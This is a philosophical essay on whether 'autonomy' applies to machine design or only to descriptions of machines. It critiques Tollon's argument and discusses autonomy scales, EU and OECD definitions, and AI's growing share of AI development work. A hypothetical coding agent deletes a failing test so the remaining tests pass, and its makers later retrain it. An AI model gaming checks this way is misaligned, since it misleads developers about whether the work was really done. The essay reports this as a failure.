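# Whether autonomy belongs to the design of machines or only to descriptions of them

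## What it means to call a machine autonomous

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it can carry out a task without a person controlling it along the way. They use the word for robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars, weapons that select their own targets and, more recently, AI agents, which are programs built around a language model to act on a computer as well as produce text. Philosophers use the same word for the capacity to live by principles one accepts as one's own, which they have mostly reserved for people. They disagree about whether the two uses have much in common, and some doubt that the machines are autonomous even in the engineers' sense.

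Suppose a software team leaves an AI coding agent running overnight. Several automated tests of the team's program have started to fail, so a developer tells the agent to get them passing again and goes home. The agent reads the error messages, makes a plan, edits files, reruns the tests, and drops one repair because it breaks something else. Nobody approves these steps or foresaw them in detail. But people are still involved. A company trained the underlying model, the developer set the goal and chose which files the agent could reach, and anyone on the team can stop it from home.

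Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, found in 2026 that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Its earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches (the top one in a thousand) had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes by January 2026. By default, a user has to approve every action. New users let every action run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%, though experienced users also interrupted more often. Anthropic also trains the model to stop and ask when a task is ambiguous. The company concludes that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system"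 and depends on the model, the user and the product together.

### Three senses of the word

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). According to Gransche's *Normgiving Technology?* (2024), the word first meant a state's right to make its own laws, free of foreign rule and domestic tyranny. Immanuel Kant applied it to persons, arguing that a rational will is subject to the moral law only because it can regard itself as the law's author. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it operates by itself, whether or not it makes its own laws.

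Engineering autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a task without ongoing human control. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it weak autonomy because it concerns only the means of reaching a goal that someone else supplies. To be autonomous in this sense, the coding agent only has to get through the night's work without anyone directing it.

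Current definitions differ over where to look for this ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, measure how far an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", which makes autonomy depend on the builders' decisions. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) adopts a definition that counts human intervention only "after deployment", so earlier human involvement does not make a machine less autonomous. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a much stricter test, under which an agent is autonomous only if no principal retains authority over it. A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that can direct or stop it. The coding agent fails this test whatever it does, because a principal retains authority over it. An agent whose maker had given up all authority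 would pass, even if the maker had chosen every one of its goals.

Moral autonomy is the capacity to govern one's conduct by reasons or principles one can claim as one's own, and many philosophers hold that moral responsibility requires it. One need not have invented the principles. Gransche points out that people take theirs largely from tradition and society, and are autonomous because they can accept a rule as binding or reject it. He imagines a car with this kind of autonomy, which might refuse to drive to Munich because it would rather rev its engine, and so would be useless as a car. To be morally autonomous, the coding agent would have to be able to consider whether the tests are worth repairing, and accept or refuse the job for its own reasons. A refusal instilled by its trainers would not obviously count. Some authors think machines could meet this standard. *Artificial Persons*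 (2026) argues that an AI system would be deciding for itself what to value if it had ends it could articulate, defend and revise on reasonable grounds.

Constitutive autonomy, a concept from biology, is the property of a system, such as a living cell, whose own processes produce and maintain it as a distinct thing. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), these processes regenerate the constraints that channel them (a cell's membrane would be an example), while matter keeps flowing in and out. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) contrasts this with behavioural autonomy, stable and flexible conduct in an environment, which self-driving cars and the Curiosity rover also have. To be constitutively autonomous, the coding agent would have to maintain its own hardware, power supply and stored parameters through the work it does. Repairing tests doesn't maintain any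 of these, and the agent's parameters stay unchanged on a disk when it halts, unlike a cell, which falls apart when its processes stop.

Autonomy in any of these senses differs from automation, which means carrying out steps that someone fixed in advance. A script that reruns failing tests at midnight is automated, and anyone who knows its rules can predict what it will do. Gransche thinks many abilities people now call autonomous are really automated.

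Agency is the capacity to act. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, distinguish the causal agency of an alarm clock that goes off from the intentional agency of a person who tells a friend it is time to go. Feng and colleagues note that an agent can have more agency and less autonomy. A coding agent, for example, might be able to publish software but need a human to approve each release. The adjective "agentic" adds to the confusion because, according to *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), software engineers use it as a technical term for goal-directed, tool-using systems, while philosophers read it as a claim about intention.

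Autonomy also differs from intelligence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy, an agent's independence from its user, from capability, its performance on benchmarks. A model that programs superbly but asks before every command has high capability and hardly any autonomy. According to the same paper, most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, which is a reason to read published autonomy ratings with care.

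### Self-governance as control

A steam engine does not give itself laws, so "self-governing" must mean something else when applied to machines. In *Autonomy*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, Wheeler proposes that it means control. His model is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed. On his account, self-governance is control over oneself or over some relevant aspect of one's activity.

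Control in this sense does not have to be total. A footballer taking a free kick controls the kick without controlling gravity or the wind. Wheeler also accepts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that one can sometimes control a self-controlling thing by arranging its circumstances and still leave it autonomous, because it responds through its own mechanisms. The developer arguably controls the coding agent this way by wording the instruction and choosing the files.

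On this reading, autonomy comes in degrees. Wheeler takes three scales from Margaret Boden, who worked on the philosophy of artificial life. They measure how far a system's own past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arise within the system rather than from outside design, and how far the system can reflect on them and change them. The coding agent would get a mixed score. Training shaped nearly everything it does, but other people chose that training, so it only loosely counts as the agent's own experience. No programmer wrote a rule for tonight's repairs. The agent can revise its plan when a repair fails, but it normally could not rewrite the underlying model.

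A machine could score high on Boden's scales and still lack what Wheeler calls full autonomy. A fully autonomous agent must also be able to form its own life-plan and modify it in light of experience. Wheeler distinguishes this from a milder autonomy, which a system has once people give it significant control in some domain. Self-driving cars have the milder kind, and so does the coding agent for one night and one set of files.

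Whether people have ceded control is a question of fact. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, argue that the word "autonomous" is also descriptive when applied to a machine. It means that a robot deals with its surroundings without remote control. The word is normative when applied to a person, because calling a patient autonomous means, among other things, that doctors must ask for consent.

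Funk and Coeckelbergh add detail to the descriptive side by ranking six forms of tool according to how much of the energy, movement and control each has taken over from the human body. The user of a hand axe supplies all three. A weaving machine has its own energy and performs the routine motions. Robots solve some problems themselves and, in the fifth form, "technical semi-autonomy", set some of their own aims while people watch, ready to intervene. Full autonomy appears only in the sixth form, which they called science fiction in 2020. The coding agent seems to belong in the fifth form, since it sets itself intermediate aims and its developer can intervene.

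They warn against sliding from fact to value, so that a true report about remote control starts to sound like a claim that the robot is free or to blame. The separation is not complete, and they concede that the descriptive use may have normative implications. It has such implications whenever a company tells customers that a car is autonomous, because some of them will take that as permission to stop watching the road.

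### Johnson and Noorman's three kinds of agency

Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman drew a similar boundary in 2014, in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. They asked in what sense an artefact, a thing people have made, can be an agent, and found three conceptions in use.

The least demanding kind of agency is causal contribution. A refrigerator's thermostat helps its owner by keeping food from spoiling, though only in combination with people who plug the refrigerator in, pay the bill and run the power station. The second kind, acting for someone, adds delegation. A traffic light does the work of a police officer at a crossing, and tax software does some of the work of an accountant. Johnson and Noorman regard this as a helpful but limited metaphor, because delegating a task to software, unlike delegating it to an accountant, does not hand over responsibility.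 The third kind, autonomous agency, belongs to beings that act on their own thoughts, decisions and intentions. A person who keeps a promise because she gave her word acts for a reason, whereas an artefact's behaviour, in their view, is only the result of causes.

The coding agent plainly contributes causally, since the tests pass in the morning, and it acts for the developer. Autonomous agency is harder to judge, because the phrase runs together moral autonomy and mere independence from immediate human control. Johnson and Noorman advise keeping the engineering sense for machines and the moral sense for humans. Moral autonomy grounds rights and responsibility, they argue, and the ability to run unattended grounds neither. (Johnson's wider case against machine moral agency adds that a computer system's intentionality always derives from its designers and users.)

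This is good advice about keeping two meanings apart, but it assumes that the engineering sense fits machines, and their own example of a refrigerator raises doubt about that. They say some people might call it autonomous because it maintains its temperature "on its own", but it seems autonomous only if we consider the metal box without the grid, the electrician and the owner. They make the same point about an aircraft's automatic pilot, which works only as one component in a larger system of people and equipment. Similarly, no human takes part in the coding agent's activity between dusk and dawn, but many people are involved once we include the months of training or the team that wrote the tests.

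### Three meanings of "design"

In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* (2019), Fabio Tollon argued that the concept of autonomy currently "cannot refer at the level of the design" of artificial systems, but that it may still refer at the level at which people describe them.

A word refers at a level if a description confined to that level includes something the word could be about. Suppose a bank keeps its accounts on a magnetic disk. A physicist could list the magnetic state of every spot on the disk without needing the word "overdrawn". The word refers at the level of ledgers but not at the level of magnetism, and nobody concludes from this that overdrafts are unreal. If an account has money in it, "overdrawn" makes sense at the level of ledgers but is false of that account. Saying that a word "cannot refer" could therefore mean either that it has nothing to be about at that level or that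 it is false of the thing being described.

"Design" is no clearer, and Tollon uses it in more than one way. He writes of the stage in which people get a system ready to run, of autonomy as a "design specification" in AI research, and of design as a "level of description". Three meanings are worth separating:

- Design as making is the process by which people, and now also AI systems, build, train, test and repair a system. For the coding agent it includes the training of the model and any fix its makers issue after a bad night.
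- Design as specification is the statement of what a system is meant to do and with how much human involvement. A line in the product plan that tells engineers to let the agent work until the tests pass, but to make it ask before deleting anything, belongs here.
- The designer's view is a description of a system in terms of its internal workings, such as its code or a lookup table. For the coding agent it would cover the model's parameters and the loop that feeds test results back into the model.

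People take part in making the coding agent from beginning to end, so "autonomous", in the sense of "without human control", seems false of that process. The specification, however, may require that independence. The designer's view lists parameters and loops, and may include no people for the agent to be independent of. The user's view describes what can be observed from outside while the system runs. A developer who comes in the next morning has this view, and sees a log of eight hours' work that nobody steered.

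## The argument that autonomy does not apply to the design of machines

Tollon's case against autonomy at the level of design takes up about a page of his paper. He aims it at Johnson and Noorman, who were content for engineers to go on calling machines autonomous as long as nobody confused this with the moral sense. Tollon replies that we need not worry about the confusion, because the engineers' sense "fails to refer successfully" in the first place. His reasoning has five steps:

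1. To call a machine autonomous, in the engineering sense, is to say that it is independent of human control.
2. An AI system has a "getting ready" stage, in which people prepare it for a task, and a "running" stage, in which it does the task. Its competence comes from both.
3. When a running system hits an error, its developers take it back to the getting-ready stage to mend it. The system therefore cycles between the stages, and it becomes unclear which of its states are the autonomous ones.
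4. So people take part throughout, at the level of design.
5. So "autonomous" cannot refer at that level, and we should not speak of autonomous AI when we are discussing design.

The argument depends on step 1 defining autonomy as "independence from human control". Shortly before, Tollon gives a different definition, on which a machine is autonomous if it can change its state without some external influence directly causing the change. He remarks that a thermostat can do this. The argument would not work with that definition, because an engineer who trains a model in March does not directly cause an edit that the model makes in November. Her work counts against the model's autonomy only if the definition leaves out "directly", as the one in step 1 does.

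### Alterman's two stages

Steps 2 and 3 come from the computer scientist Richard Alterman. In *Rethinking Autonomy* (2000), he objected to AI researchers splitting a system's life into development and deployment and then treating the deployed system as fully autonomous. In practice, the researchers watched people use the system and adjusted it in response, so it alternated between autonomous and non-autonomous learning. Its programmers had also given it its purpose and initial knowledge. If such a system is intelligent, Alterman thought, most of the credit goes to its development, which he described as "a joint person–machine practice".

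Alterman concluded that developers should stop aiming for autonomy. In his view, a good system adapts to the habits of the people who use it and keeps learning from them while it runs. The user then becomes part of the running system, and intelligence "emerges from the history of interactions between system and user".

Alterman's thesis is about intelligence and who deserves credit for it. Tollon turns it into a thesis about the word "autonomous", which does not follow, since a pupil may owe nearly all her competence to a teacher and still take the exam alone. Alterman also includes a person in the running stage, which Tollon does not discuss. This would complicate Tollon's position, because he hopes to keep autonomy in our descriptions of running systems, and a description of Alterman's running system includes its user.

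The overnight coding agent goes through the same cycle. Its makers train a model on text and code, and then on programming tasks whose results a computer can check. Engineers write the loop that lets the model run commands, testers try it on programs with known faults, and the company releases it. A developer then leaves it to work overnight. Suppose the agent cannot get the program to pass one test, so it deletes the test, and all the remaining tests pass. The developer finds out the next morning and complains. The makers collect similar cases, retrain the model to leave tests alone, add a check on deletions, try the new version on the same faulty programs, and release it. On Tollon's account, the agent has gone back to getting ready, and its better conduct after the new release will result from both stages.

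That is accurate as a history of the product, which goes through the cycle over several months. But someone who says that the agent worked autonomously usually means a single run, and nobody sent last night's run back to the developers. The makers built a new version while copies of the old one kept working for other customers. Much error-handling also now happens entirely while the system is running. In Tollon's example, a system meets an error as it starts to run and has to go back to its developers. The coding agent met several errors during its run, dropped a repair that made things worse and tried another.

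Besides, anything that alternates between autonomous and non-autonomous periods is autonomous some of the time. Similarly, a ship that returns to dry dock every few years is still at sea in between, even if it is hard to say where in the harbour its voyage began.

### Being made by people and being controlled by them

The most important inference is that a machine is dependent because its makers were involved in producing it. This has some plausibility, because making a thing can be a way of controlling it. Whoever wrote a script that reruns failing tests at midnight controls every step of it, even while asleep. The same is true of a drone that flies to coordinates someone typed in before take-off. The drone is Tollon's own example, though he says that it "acts autonomously".

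In those cases the makers settled in advance everything that the machine would do. The coding agent's makers gave it habits and limits, but neither they nor the developer could have listed tonight's repairs beforehand. So we need to know how much of the run people fixed in advance, and we can't learn that from the fact that they helped make the agent. Tollon comes close to this point when he suggests that we should perhaps ask how a system's behaviour might be independent from its human designers, instead of asking whether the system is autonomous. By his own definition, that is still the question of whether it is autonomous, but it allows for degrees.

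Bryson (2026) revives the inference for language models in *Limits of Autonomy*, a set of conference slides. The slides draw a model as a large foundation derived from human culture, with guardrails that people designed and trained, and a layer of memory about the particular user. Bryson concludes that the model is "by no means autonomous". The drawing fairly shows that nearly everything in such a model came from people, but this is separate from whether anyone is directing the model while it works. A company could build two agents on the same foundation, one that asks permission before every command and one that never asks.

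The argument may also prove too much, since people are raised and schooled by others. A surgeon's competence comes from her teachers as well as her practice, and a hospital may send her back for training if she makes mistakes. She too alternates between preparing and working. If this showed that she was not independent of human control, then machines would not lack any independence that surgeons have.

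Tollon could accept the parallel. The surgeon was not independent of other people at the level of her training, but nobody thinks this settles whether she now operates unsupervised. The same conclusion about a machine's design would also leave open whether the machine now operates unsupervised.

Tollon could also say that raising a person differs from designing a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes an autonomous person's motives as her own and not "the product of manipulative or distorting external forces". This condition allows ordinary schooling, but one might argue that it rules out training a model to want what its makers want. However, it applies to moral autonomy, and Tollon says that the engineering sense is the one that fails to refer. The engineering sense has no such condition, so he would need a difference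 between upbringing and design that bears on control.

### Whose goals the machine pursues

A more promising difference concerns purposes. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that AI systems can behave autonomously but argues that they still depend on people, because people set their goals.

Popa's main example is software that monitors someone's mental health. A chatbot with fixed replies can run without human intervention, which is one thing engineers mean by autonomy. The monitoring software also learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it and decides when to suggest a helpline, so it pursues a goal under changing conditions. But the goal of getting people to seek help belongs to its designers, and Popa argues that any goals the software sets for itself are sub-goals of that one. Animals are different, in her view, because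 we can explain their goals of survival and reproduction through biology, without mentioning anyone's project.

She holds this view even of artificial organisms that reproduce. If researchers made them reproduce because that used fewer resources than building each generation from scratch, the research aims would still explain why the offspring existed and what they did.

This is a better argument than the one from getting ready, because the dependence it identifies continues while the agent works unsupervised. Even at three in the morning, with nobody watching, the coding agent is working on those tests because a developer wants them to pass. The argument also distinguishes the agent, which was made to do its job, from the surgeon, whose teachers trained her for hers but whose parents presumably did not have her for that purpose.

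Still, a machine can have engineering autonomy while pursuing someone else's goal. A night watchman guards what his employer tells him to guard, but nobody directs his rounds. Popa does not deny this, and she grants AI systems a minimal kind of agency, which requires only that a system be distinct from its surroundings and act in them by itself according to some goal or norm. But she argues that an analysis which leaves out the people behind the goal will go wrong, especially when something breaks and we want to know who is responsible.

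Popa's assumption that designers set the goal a system pursues is more doubtful for systems that learn. The agent that deleted a test behaved as though its aim were a clean report, which neither its makers nor the developer wanted. Popa discusses a similar case from a 2004 paper by Matthias, in which a robot toy learns to run around the flat and injures a child. She says the toy served its goal of entertaining but broke a safety norm that its designers should have taken into account. Judging a system by such norms seems the right way to decide what counts as a malfunction, but it doesn't explain what guided the toy or the agent, since the human goal was the same when they worked well as when they didn't.

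### The definition, and which "design" the argument needs

Defining autonomy as "independence from human control" is both too broad and too narrow. The definition includes hurricanes and a robot vacuum cleaner with a jammed off-switch, which has become harder to control without getting any better at cleaning. Engineers want a machine to carry out a task without *ongoing* control, so training it in March doesn't make it less autonomous on a night in November. If earlier design or training counted as control, no artefact could qualify, and engineers would need another word to distinguish a drone that flies itself from one that a pilot flies by radio.

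An older proposal defines autonomy by the machine's own features. Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, asked which attributes lead us to call a system autonomous, on the grounds that anyone who wants to build such a system has to know them first. On this approach, operating without people is at most a sign of autonomy. The best definition may vary with the subject, as Wheeler says of autonomy generally. But Tollon has less choice than most, because he is correcting the way engineers talk and so needs the sense they use.

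The word "design" is a bigger problem for his argument. If it means the making of a system, his premises are true, but they show only that the making is not independent of human control, not that the phrase "independent of human control" is meaningless when applied to it. Few engineers would be surprised that the making depends on human control, since calling a vehicle autonomous does not imply that it designed itself.

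If "design" means the specification, the argument doesn't show that autonomy has no place in it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats the level of autonomy as something that developers choose, and Tollon himself calls autonomy a design specification that has "almost reached the level of ideology" in AI research. Engineers may fail to meet a requirement for autonomy, but they could hardly aim to meet it if "autonomy" referred to nothing.

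"Cannot refer" best fits the remaining view, the designer's, because a description in terms of code and parameters includes neither people nor their absence. But the cycle of repair doesn't explain this, since the word "autonomy" would be missing from a list of parameters even if no human had ever touched the machine.

Tollon's qualification "at least for now" suggests that his claim depends on "design" meaning the process of making a machine. People carry out that process today, but it might one day go on without them, whereas better machines will not add a term for independence to a list of parameters. The defensible version of his claim is therefore that people currently control the making of AI systems. That is true, or at least was in 2019, but it leaves open whether a finished system can work by itself.

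### What Tollon offers for the other half

The positive half of Tollon's thesis is that autonomy "may plausibly refer at the level of our descriptions", but his paper contains almost no argument for it. He introduces the second part of his critique as the part about description, then uses it to object that Johnson's idea of moral autonomy brings in the dispute over free will. He mentions some accounts of autonomy that he thinks would avoid the dispute, including the ability to act in accordance with one's aims and the ability to govern oneself. He does not develop any of them or apply one to a machine, and he explicitly leaves the positive account to other philosophers.

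His master's thesis from the same year, *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (2019), defends a functionalist account of moral agency, on which a machine can be a moral agent without the inner states that philosophers usually require. He sees a strong case that machines already are moral agents or very soon will be. This gives some idea of how he might defend describing machines as autonomous. But moral agency is a further claim, since one can think that a machine runs by itself without thinking that it can be a moral agent.

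Tollon argues that autonomy does not apply to the design of machines, but only leaves room for the claim that it applies to descriptions of them. Showing that a word does not apply at one level does not show that it applies at another. "Overdrawn", for example, has no place in a physicist's description of a disk or in a description of the disk's colour.

### "At least for now"

Tollon explains the qualification in a footnote. He writes that machines may come to be autonomous in the engineering sense, which would mean they could set their own goals and update their own programming. His intuition is that this is inevitable, though he says arguing for it is beyond the scope of his paper.

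The footnote is hard to reconcile with the argument above it. If human involvement in a machine's making rules out autonomy, no later ability could help, because a machine that rewrites itself is still one that people built. By allowing that such a machine would be autonomous, Tollon concedes that its origin is not decisive. The two conditions are also much more demanding than independence from human control, since many people work unsupervised for years on goals that someone else gave them.

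Popa would presumably also resist the footnote. If every goal a machine sets is a sub-goal of some human project, setting goals would not make it independent of its designers. She and Tollon agree about the machines of their day, but he expects machines to stop depending on their designers, and her argument gives no reason to expect that.

Since 2019, AI has taken over some of the preparation that people used to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that for most of AI's history "humans drove every step". The company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began copying snippets from chatbots. Later they let agents edit whole files, and by mid-2026 the agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents.

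According to Anthropic's October securities filing, which LeMagIT covered in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer's daily code contributions in the third quarter were also more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the filing. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at the leading companies.

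Writing code is only part of building a model, so a system that writes 90% of the code could make a much smaller share of the decisions. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development as a whole in August, up from under 1% in February. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that "led" meant Claude could complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", under human supervision. Claude collaborated on about 90% of the work, which meant doing large chunks of it under close human direction. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rise since February is probably more reliable than the exact percentage.

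An outside assessment also supports this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. AI is clearly doing a real part of the preparation, but outsiders can't yet say very precisely how much.

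This undermines Alterman's version of the premise that people take part throughout, because that version was about credit. In 2000, people did the vast majority of the work in the "joint person–machine practice" of building a system. At Anthropic, that is no longer true of the code. If the coding agent deletes a test tonight, another agent may well write the correction and the checks on it, and a person may only ask for the change and approve it.

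Tollon's version is about control, which doesn't require doing the work. A ship's captain controls the ship without shovelling coal. People have mostly moved to direction and review, and control consists of those activities. Users of coding agents show the same division of labour. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions analysed in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. By this standard the premise still holds, because people still decide what the next model should be good at and can refuse to release it.

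The argument is weaker, though, because both remaining jobs are under pressure. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June. An engineer who contributes 45 times as much code as in 2024 cannot be reading it 45 times as fast, so either other models do much of the checking or some of it goes undone. A reviewer who approves code she has no time to read still takes part in the process but has little control over it.

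The direction of research is shifting to Claude too, though more slowly. In an internal experiment that The Next Web described in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step in real research sessions with a human researcher's. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The comparisons came from difficult points in the sessions, so the score may not carry over to routine decisions or to the choice of what to research. The most relevant figure for Tollon's premise would be the share of changes reaching a new model that no one could have stopped. That share could be zero at a company where Claude writes all the code and higher at one where people write half of it.

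Neither condition in Tollon's footnote has been met. Claude helps write the software that trains its successor, but this is different from a running model updating itself, and people choose the goals of the research. Anthropic said in June that no AI system could yet design and develop its own successor autonomously.

Suppose one did, and it built the next coding agent with no human help. The making of the agent would then be "independent of human control", and Tollon's objection would no longer apply. But the agent itself might be no more independent than one built by people. It could still stop to ask the developer's permission before every command, just as a thermostat from a fully automated factory still needs someone to set the temperature.

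## Autonomy as something engineers and laws specify

An AI agent stops to ask permission because the people who built it or set it up wanted it to. They can decide in advance how much it should do alone, build it accordingly and test whether it behaves as planned, just as engineers do with the maximum load of a bridge. This is the best practical reply to Tollon, because "maximum load" refers to a property of the bridge even though people built the bridge to have it.

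### A scale of levels

Requirements for autonomy are usually expressed as a scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define an agent's autonomy as its capacity to act without external direction or control, and distinguish six levels. At higher levels, the agent does more by itself and its principal does less. The last column of this table applies their levels to the overnight coding agent.

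| Level | What the system does | What the principal does | The coding agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.0, no autonomy | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything | Runs the exact command the developer types |
| A.1, restricted | Performs one automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks | Reruns the tests, while the developer makes every edit |
| A.2, partial | Performs a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time | Edits and tests while the developer watches |
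| A.3, intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions | Works all night, but waits for permission to delete a test |
| A.4, high | Performs all tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees it when those circumstances do not hold | Makes any change inside one folder, and asks about the rest |
| A.5, full | Performs all tasks | Exercises no oversight or control | Changes anything on the team's systems, and nobody supervises it |

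The developer's choices largely determine an agent's level of autonomy. An agent that must wait for permission before deleting a test is at A.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also place Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at this level when it had tools such as control of a web browser. If the developer lets the same agent act freely inside one folder, it moves to A.4. Because the principal loses control at A.5, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that level is undesirable unless the system is wholly contained, robustly aligned and significantly limited in what it can do.

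The scale mixes facts about a system's abilities, such as that it can perform most tasks independently, with rules for people, such as the requirement at A.2 that the principal stay engaged. If an agent can finish a night's work alone but its team insists on approving every step, it is not obvious where on the scale the agent belongs.

### Choosing a level and checking it

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* avoids this problem by defining its levels through the user's role alone. *Defining AI Agents* contrasts this approach with scales like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, which rest on how well the agent performs tasks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang distinguish five roles:

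- An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences, but may have no way to take over directly.
- An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

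To show that the level is a design decision, they imagine giving one agent the same request at every level, with the same model, tools and computer. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When she is an operator, she opens the browser herself and the agent suggests search terms. When she is an observer, the agent plans the research, downloads data, writes the analysis code and delivers a finished report.

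*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds a similar distinction into a procedure for organisations. It rates an agent's technical capabilities on one scale and the autonomy an organisation allows it on another. The agent's capability sets only the maximum level of autonomy an organisation can allow, so a cautious hospital and a software start-up could reasonably give the same agent different levels.

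Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify an agent's level of autonomy. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it works at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests and issue a certificate. The certificate would lapse if the developer later gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment, because either change could alter when the agent consults its user.

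In the proposed tests, the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user. If it reaches the required success rate, it counts as fully autonomous. If not, the testers repeat the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. Its level of autonomy depends on how much help it needed.

This makes autonomy measurable, but the test does not quite measure a design decision, because the rating also depends on how capable the agent is at the chosen tasks. Feng and colleagues wanted to keep capability separate. Suppose the makers of a coding agent design it never to consult anyone, and it fails half of the tasks. It may then get no rating, since it never asks for the testers' help. On easier tasks, it would pass alone and get the top rating with the same design.

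Engineers also know less about how to build a system with a given level of autonomy than about how to choose that level. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) found no systematic account of the architectural tactics engineers could use to raise or lower an agent's autonomy. The comparison with bridges therefore slightly overstates what engineers can do, though a level of autonomy can be a design requirement before they can meet it reliably.

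### The wording of laws and standards

Legislators and standards bodies also include autonomy in their definitions of AI systems, but they differ on whether it is a matter of design. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, stated that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Its 2023 revision dropped the reference to design, stating only that AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adopted much of the revised definition but kept the older phrase, defining an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". According to a recital, this means that such systems have some degree of independence from human involvement.

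The EU's wording emphasizes what the makers intended, while the OECD's newer wording emphasizes how systems turn out. The difference would matter for a system that became more independent than anyone had planned, such as a chatbot that its users connect to their email and leave running. It probably has little effect on which products the Act covers, because "varying levels" sets no minimum and most makers intend at least some independence. But the Act treats autonomy as something a system can be designed to have, and Tollon says we should not treat it that way.

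The driving levels in J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, depend on design even more directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale from this standard. At Level 2, a car combines several automated functions, but its driver must remain engaged. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4, nobody has to intervene under those conditions, and at Level 5, the car can drive under all conditions.

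The manufacturer assigns a car's automation level according to what it designed the driving feature to do, not by measuring how the car performs. A feature designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel. If "autonomous" meant "Level 4 or above", the word would apply to a car's specification before anyone had seen the car drive.

The SAE standard J3016 advises against calling vehicles autonomous. One reason is that people had broadened the word until it meant only "automated". Another is that the word hides whether a vehicle relies on communication with outside entities; one that does would be more accurately called "cooperative". The standard adds that autonomy in law means self-governance, and that even the most advanced driving systems are not self-governing, because they follow algorithms and their users' commands. SAE therefore uses the term "levels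 of driving automation".

This concedes a real point to Tollon. Engineers can specify, build and test everything they care about in terms of automation or user involvement, and they may well be better off without the word "autonomous". But a badly chosen word can still refer to something, and the driving levels do so whether they are called levels of automation or levels of autonomy.

### Independence from whom, and in what task

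A more serious difficulty is that a level seems to describe a machine's relation to other things, although it looks like a property of the machine. The robotics researchers Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues raised this objection in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). They were criticizing the scale from which most discussion of levels derives, which Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 after studying remotely operated underwater robots. Its ten levels run from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale to describe "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams.

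Johnson and colleagues separate two senses of autonomy that such scales combine. Self-sufficiency is the ability to operate without outside help. A robot vacuum cleaner is self-sufficient if it can clean a room unassisted. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, which a Mars rover lacks while NASA's engineers tightly control it. Self-sufficiency describes what a machine can do, while self-directedness is more prescriptive because it depends largely on what people permit.

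A computer might find the options, select one and carry it out, but only when a person requests each of the first two steps and approves the last. Sheridan and Verplank's scale puts a machine much like this at level six of ten, so we might call it semi-autonomous. It is also fully self-sufficient, since it does all of the work, and has no self-directedness. A coding agent that asks before every command is much the same.

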